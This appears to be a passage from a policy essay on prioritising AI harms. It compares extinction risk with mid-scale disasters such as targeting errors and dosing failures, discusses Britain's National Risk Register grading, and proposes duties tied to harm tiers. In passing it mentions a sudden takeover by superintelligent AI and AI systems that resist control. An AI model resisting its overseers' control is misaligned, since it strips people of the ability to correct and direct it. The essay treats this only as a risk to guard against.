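On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive now, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody, since those people would never exist. Extinction would then be about 800 times as bad as a catastrophe that killed 10 million people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would have an expected toll of 8 million deaths, compared with 10 million if the smaller catastrophe were certain.

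Counting only people alive today removes the astronomical numbers of future lives but leaves a strong case for preventing extinction. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world's population at the time, and that most people would consider this a considerable harm. Lewis concludes that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be very cost-effective.

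Ord's *Appendix B* (2020) argues that person-affecting views also often give counterintuitive answers, particularly about avoiding bad lives. If creating a happy person is neutral because they would not otherwise have existed to miss anything, it is hard to explain why creating someone who would only suffer is wrong. Parfit found a related problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a policy that ruins the world in 300 years may be worse for nobody, because the people living then would not have existed without it. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that handled all such cases. With the theory unsettled, it seems reasonable to give future lives some weight, but not to treat 10^16 as a count of deaths.

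### Very small chances

Some critics accept the calculations but refuse to act on them when the chance of success is tiny. Suppose a government can either save 10 million people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Bostrom's figures favor the second option, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Anyone who always follows such calculations could also end up giving everything to whoever describes the largest possible benefit.

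But a rule to ignore tiny probabilities also causes problems. If 10,000 people could each reduce the risk of a disaster by one in a million, and all of them ignored chances that small, together they would pass up a 1% reduction. It makes more sense to judge their combined effort than each person's share.

The probabilities discussed for AI aren't tiny. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. The objection has force against someone who claims that a small donation outweighs a famine because of a 1 in 100 million chance, but much less against a program that might lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, although the estimate of the program's effect may be little more than a guess.

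Even people who care mainly about the distant future disagree about whether preventing extinction should come first. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but make all later civilization 5% less good. If the best outcome is worth 100, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, recommends accepting. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want more work on the values, institutions and distributions of power that could become permanent this century. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the accompanying forum post, replies that most permanent changes for the worse would lose over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. On either view, a stolen election that kills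 nobody could matter more than one would expect from its place outside the mid-scale band.

### The case without future generations

Governments may not need to settle this question before they spend more on prevention. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the value of future generations would be too demanding. It could justify heavy taxes, underground colonies and cuts to medical care for a minuscule reduction in risk, and voters would reject it. They propose using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

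They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, far above the mid-scale band. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They consider a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccines, better laboratory safety, monitoring for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They assume these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

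With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion. Since the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

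The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about what each measure would do. On their cautious figures, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so they wouldn't be worth their cost if the true reduction were half what Shulman and Thornley assume. The measures also include at most about $10 billion of spending on AI, so their success as a package wouldn't show that any particular AI program was worthwhile.

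A footnote contains a stronger argument for work on mid-scale disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance each year, reducing the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation uses the cost of a disaster that has happened and an approximate historical frequency. There is no comparable frequency for AI accidents, but the method would work for them once there were enough data.

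However, the method can leave out the harm from military accidents because its main calculation counts only American deaths. It would give no weight to the 157 people killed at Minab. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners too, as American climate policy did under President Biden.

### Could a limited disaster lead to extinction?

Ten million people are about 0.1% of the world's population. A disaster that killed that many could threaten humanity's survival only by setting off something larger or by leaving societies less able to cope with the next shock.

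*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, AI causes a long series of smaller harms, including disinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. Each makes society a little less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. A mid-scale catastrophe could be one of the earlier harms or the final shock. If this is right, some work on everyday harms is also work on existential risk, and the line between AI ethics and AI safety is partly artificial.

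*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals would kill 200 people on its own, and false medical advice spread by AI would kill 300. If both happen in the same week, people made ill by the advice can't get treatment, and 2,000 might die instead of 500. The danger doesn't depend on rogue superintelligence, because Bales also assumes that no one actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit.

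There is decent evidence that AI can contribute to the individual harms, and these plausibly interact, since a hospital without power copes badly with an epidemic. But there is hardly any evidence that they could lead to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Bales argues only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as better cyber defense. A series of harms also doesn't have to accumulate, because societies often recover between shocks and sometimes prepare better for the next one.

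War is a more concrete route. Suppose an AI targeting error kills 500 soldiers of a nuclear-armed country, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the response escalates into a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people. The expected death toll from the war is 500,000, a thousand times the toll of the error. The Cuban Missile Crisis and many declassified false alarms are evidence for the early part of this chain. Shulman and Thornley cite one combined estimate that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. None of this shows how often an AI accident would trigger such a war.

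Researchers also disagree about what would follow such a war. One cited researcher estimates that famine would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects a less severe nuclear winter and better emergency measures, but still billions of casualties. Some scientists doubt that the climate effects would be so bad.

Humanity would probably recover even from a full-scale nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of such a war in the next century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. These estimates imply about a 1 in 50 chance that a full-scale nuclear war would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. That figure is a judgment based on little historical evidence. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, but no industrial civilization has had to rebuild after a worldwide collapse.

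With that figure, the targeting error has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's sums should take that very seriously, so the extinction-first argument can support work on some mid-scale accidents. But it gives much less reason to prevent accidents that are unlikely to start a war, such as a faulty dosing model killing patients at 400 hospitals.

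### Warning shots

A limited disaster might also make extinction less likely by frightening governments into reforms that prevent something worse. People in AI safety sometimes call such an event a warning shot.

Past crises have sometimes led to better prevention. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Donors who remembered the Somali famine of 2011 responded earlier when famine threatened again in 2017. A disaster can make a danger more vivid than forecasts can, and it can weaken the companies or officials who opposed reform.

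Even a large disaster may not lead to enough prevention. COVID-19 killed more than 1.2 million Americans, yet Shulman and Thornley still find that the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes. Reforms can also be temporary. The Pentagon adopted a plan to protect civilians the year after the 2021 Kabul drone strike, but had dismantled most of the plan by the time of the Minab strike.

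A disaster may also prompt the wrong response. After a mistaken strike, a military might fix its target database and do nothing about AI systems that resist control. After a cyberattack by a rival, a government might speed up its own AI program and drop safety tests that slow it down. A list of precedents probably overstates how often warning shots lead to reform, because people tend to remember successful reforms more easily than disasters that changed nothing.

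None of this is a reason to let a disaster happen. Someone who knows enough to choose not to prevent it already has much of the evidence that reform requires, and could publish it. The deaths would be certain, but nobody can be sure that the disaster would stay small or that the response would be sensible. Letting it happen would also mean using the victims, without their consent, to persuade other people. Investigators can learn a lot from near misses, tests and the accidents that happen anyway, if someone publishes the findings.

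### What present victims are owed

The arguments so far mostly compare totals. Much of AI ethics starts instead from what people are owed by those who harm them. The Minab families have a claim on the US military for an honest account of the strike, and a family that loses its benefits because of faulty software has a claim on the agency that used it. These claims are no weaker because 10^16 people might live later. Thorstad notes that critics of longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future) appeal to rights and duties of repair as well as doubts about the numbers.

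Uncertainty is also some reason to prioritize known harms. If engineers correct a dosing error, hospitals can check within months whether fewer patients are dying. Nobody can check whether a research program lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, and a program that accidentally raised it could look just as successful. When a problem is measurable, funders can see that a program isn't working and spend the money elsewhere.

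A danger that is hard to measure may still be large. Bostrom compares it to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe to enter while no one knows whether the lion is there. Extinction would also kill the people who have a claim to help today, so concern for them is a reason to prevent it.

The duty to repair harm falls mainly on whoever caused it. A foundation that had no part in the Minab strike can reasonably decide that its next $10 million would do more good in research on controlling advanced AI. The US military can't use the same reasoning to avoid investigating the strike or compensating the families.

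## How would a graded scheme change where effort goes?

The British government already grades the dangers it prepares for. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks, from pandemics to attacks on power stations.

### Britain's five levels

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials grade risks. For each risk, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they still consider plausible. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within five years, or two years for malicious acts, and put it in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%.

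Impact also has five levels, which combine seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these bands for deaths and cost:

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3. Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
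| 4. Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Scored on deaths alone, an accident like the Minab school strike would be level 3, and the 400 hospital deaths in the dosing example would be level 4. But officials mainly score harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. A mistaken British strike that killed 157 foreign civilians might therefore score very low on deaths.

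The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks by a separate method instead of its ordinary grading. Officials in charge of a sudden, or acute, risk must still explain how AI could make it worse. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

The 2026 edition also adds "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The guide puts it at level 4, with a 5% to 25% chance over five years. Another new scenario, an attack on a water company's control systems, could kill people and take months to repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

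The think tank CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, although it could worsen both accidents and cyberattacks. Asked in a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI was already listed as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That listing suits slow changes in the job market better than a software update that kills 400 patients within weeks.

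### Everything above 1,000 deaths

Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that stopping the scale at level 5 downplays the largest disasters. The upper limits of the first four levels are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each five times the one before. If the pattern continued, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, level 6 at 25,000, level 7 at 125,000 and level 8 at 625,000. Hilton puts COVID-19 at level 7 or 8. A disaster that killed 10 million people, the top of the mid-scale band, would be level 10.

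The British scale is fairly detailed from 50 to 1,000 deaths, but gives 1,100 deaths and 10 million the same grade. MIT FutureTech's scale, whose top grade starts at a million deaths, has too little detail at lower death tolls. A longer scale with tenfold steps would avoid both problems.

The cap matters less to people who read the scenarios as well as the grades. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. But a minister who looks only at the grid of likelihood and impact could easily miss the difference in size. In a summary of their 2023 paper, Wilson and a co-author describe two invented risks that sit close together on such a grid, although one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other. They would drop the grid and rank risks by expected harm over an agreed period.

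That would be an improvement, but the ranking would still depend on debatable choices. When Wilson and a co-author varied the scenario, the time period, the discount rate and the decision rule, the order of their six example risks changed in seven of eight analyses. Real assessments differ too. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a study by the research center CSS, found notable differences in how nine European countries rated the same five hazards, including pandemics and severe space weather.

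### Do the grades move money?

There is little evidence that grading risks changes where effort goes. The National Audit Office's *Government resilience* examined how Britain prepares for droughts, storms, heat and surface flooding, and found limited evidence that risk assessments influenced funding. The government did not track its spending on extreme weather. It also doesn't know its total spending on severe space weather, according to New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO*. Without those totals, nobody can tell whether a higher grade brings more money.

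The best evidence that grades affect preparation comes from a grade that was too low. An edition published before COVID-19 said that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. Hilton, who drew on interviews with 12 current and former civil servants, argues that this kind of underestimate led officials to concentrate their plans, stockpiles and vaccine work on influenza. However, officials may have already believed that influenza was the main threat, and that belief could have produced both the low grade and the narrow plans.

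A high grade doesn't guarantee a good plan either. *Managing Extreme Risks* (Hodgkin and Sasse, 2022) found that departments had identified pandemics as a key risk but failed to plan for economic support.

The UK government (2026) says it is speeding up its Home Defence Programme to counter dangers identified in its risk assessment. But those dangers included the conflict in the Middle East, which ministers would probably have responded to without a risk register.

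The register put the impact of water infrastructure failure at level 1 in 2025 and level 5 in 2026, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. This change may allow a better test of whether grades affect spending. Researchers could compare spending on water before and after it with spending on risks whose grades stayed the same. Even then, the new analysis might have persuaded ministers directly, whatever the grade. The change also shows that a grade can be wrong by the full length of the scale.

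### Four programs at $10 million each

Suppose a funder is choosing among four programs that each cost $10 million a year. All figures here are invented. The number of deaths a program averts is the number expected without it multiplied by the share it prevents.

| Program | What it guards against | Expected deaths a year | Share prevented | Deaths averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting safeguards | A mistaken strike that kills 150 people every five years | 30 | 30% | 9 |
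| Infrastructure safeguards | A 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that kills 20,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Benefits-system audits | 20 separate deaths a year after software wrongly stops payments | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Extinction research | A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 8 billion people die | 800,000 | 0.001% | 8 |

A funder with $20 million who divides AI harms into present injustice and extinction might consider only the audits and the extinction research, which together avert 12 deaths a year. A graded list would also include the targeting and infrastructure programs, which together avert 19 for the same money.

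If the extinction research prevents 0.01% of the expected deaths instead of 0.001%, it averts 80 deaths a year and is easily the best of the four programs. The funder who considers only two programs then averts 84 deaths, and the one with the full list can avert 90 by pairing extinction research with infrastructure. The longer list still helps, but proportionally much less.

The ranking depends on tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given amount of money can solve. Extinction research overtakes infrastructure once it prevents more than 0.00125% of the expected deaths, only a quarter above the original guess. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but the effect of targeting safeguards is easier to check because armed forces can test them in exercises.

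It makes more sense to use tiers to check that the list of candidate programs has no gaps, and then to compare what each program would achieve. Choosing by severity alone would be misleading. Extinction is in the highest tier whether the research averts 8 deaths or 80, and its expected deaths are 4,000 times those from infrastructure failures, so a funder who always started with the highest tier would choose the research in both cases.

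The example also counts only deaths averted, which leaves out the income that the audits would save for many families. Counting future generations would give extinction research much more credit. If a government counted only its own citizens, and all the victims of mistaken strikes were foreign, targeting safeguards would drop from 9 deaths averted to none.

Money also tends to have diminishing returns. If a second $10 million for infrastructure averted only five more deaths, then under the original figures a funder with $30 million would do better to spend $10 million each on infrastructure, targeting and extinction research, which would avert 27 deaths.

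### What each tier could require

Grades alone seem to have little effect on budgets, so a scheme for AI would probably need to attach duties to the grades. Several people have proposed suitable duties, though mostly without numerical thresholds.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes an AI equivalent of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with shared categories for root causes. It also proposes "safety science courts", bodies of experts from several fields that would audit models, try to replicate developers' claims and publish warnings.

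For war, Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to three things:

- a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions
- an independent review of the data and of how officers approved the strike
- a public explanation of the system's role

Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new features once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. The Pentagon did roughly the opposite with Maven. In March 2026, while still investigating Minab, it made Maven a program of record, a status meant to secure the system's funding and spread its use. A House defense bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence the choice of targets, but it would not require a pause after a disaster. Hudson also cites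 Red Cross advice that armed forces should retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

The table shows one way to assign such duties to tiers. The thresholds are only illustrations, and each tier includes the duties of those listed above it.

| Event | Added duty | Closest proposal or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A confidential record | Kasirzadeh's database |
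| One death | A report to a regulator | The EU's reporting rules |
| 10 deaths | An independent investigation with published findings | Hudson's review, which has no numerical threshold |
| 50 deaths | Money from a reserved budget to fix the cause wherever it exists | No close match in these proposals |

The table doesn't include the pause because it should depend more on whether the failure could happen again than on how many people have died. In the dosing example, a pause after the third death could save the other 397 patients. If the scheme required 50 deaths first, a pause could save at most 350. But a pause does little good after a one-off failure that engineers have already fixed.

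Pausing a system can also do harm. If the dosing software normally prevents two deaths a week, taking it out of use for four weeks leads to eight more deaths. That is a good reason to pause only the affected use, here dosing for patients with weak kidneys, just as Hudson would suspend a system only in comparable missions. An army that suspends a targeting system during a war may also expose its own soldiers to more danger, which Hudson's essay doesn't estimate.

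A reserved budget would matter most after an investigation, when officials know what went wrong but otherwise have no money to fix it. Without one, a warning may not bring more money. In the earlier comparison, funding rose after fewer than half of the 16 famine warnings and declarations.

### New cliffs and dishonest grades

Every new threshold gives operators a reason to stay just below it. A scheme with four thresholds could have four points where operators understate their figures, instead of one.

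For money, the solution is to pay only for the part of a loss above the threshold, as reinsurers do. In the earlier Maryland example, better drains could cost the state millions in lost aid. If the government instead paid 75% of the damage above the $11.67 million threshold, the state would receive only about $250,000 for the $12 million flood, so it would lose little aid by preventing it. The threshold would have to be much lower to provide the same total aid.

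An investigation can't be partial in the same way, but its probability can rise gradually with the number of deaths. A regulator might investigate one in ten accidents with 5 deaths, half of those with 20, and all of those with 50. An operator would then gain little by reporting 49 deaths instead of 50.

It is harder to stop agencies from giving their own failures low grades. In Britain, the department responsible for a risk also assesses it. Hilton heard concerns that departments overplay or underplay risks to raise or lower their priority. In 2021 a UK Parliament committee found that officials produced the national risk assessment largely in private, with limited independent challenge. An armed force that graded its own mistaken strikes would have an even stronger motive to keep the grades low.

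The best remedy is to let someone else assign the grade. Hilton points out that Switzerland sends its national assessment to an academic institute for a second opinion. For accidents, Hudson's wording is useful because "credible evidence" could come from journalists or a group such as Airwars, so a review could start before the military confirms the deaths. Outside counts can be wrong, and one side in a war may inflate them. But acting on a false count leads only to an unnecessary investigation and perhaps a short pause, and investigators can correct the grade afterwards.

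### Who loses money and who takes charge

People who work on extinction risk may worry that a graded scheme would take money from them. Kasirzadeh replies to a similar objection that visible short-term safety benefits can "legitimize and sustain" investment in existential risk. This is plausible, but Kasirzadeh gives no evidence that funders behave this way, and they might just as easily decide that the visible benefits are enough.

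A more convincing reply is that a scheme based on deaths averted takes money from extinction research only where another program would do more good. A fixed share for the middle tiers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each $10 million spent on extinction research averts 80 deaths, up to $20 million, while $10 million spent on infrastructure averts 10. A funder with $20 million who reserves half for infrastructure averts 90 deaths instead of 160. It would be safer to reserve a small amount for finding and testing mid-scale programs, and let them compete for the rest of the budget.

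In government, a longer scale might even bring more attention to the most severe risks. Wilson and a co-author found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in five national risk assessments. A register with levels for a million deaths and for a billion would at least give officials a place to record such risks.

The remaining objection is that nobody would be in charge of the risks in the middle. Each risk on the British register has a lead department, but in *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Sian Jones, a director at the National Audit Office, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that leadership across the whole system was often "quite patchy". Jones gave the example of floods, where the environment department leads but delegates the work to the Environment Agency and relies on local bodies to respond, so "things can slip through the cracks".

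AI would strain this arrangement further. The health department could lead on dosing errors, but a faulty model used in hospitals, banks and power companies would fall under at least three departments. The defense ministry would lead on targeting errors, even though its own forces would have made them.

One option is to give a single body its own detailed register. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has done this for its field with the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which supplements the national register. Another is to appoint a central official with authority over every department. The Lords committee proposed a Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and the UK government replied that it would consider them as part of a wider reform.

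For AI, a combination of departmental and central responsibility seems best. Departments know their own hospitals and power grids, so they should keep responsibility for prevention there. A central office could keep the list of AI accidents, look for faults that several sectors share, and take over grading military errors. It would also need the power to act on its findings. Hilton found no central mechanism that held departments to account for their plans, and without one an AI office could do little more than keep the list. CLTR wants the register to name the team responsible for each precaution, with a deadline and an audit.
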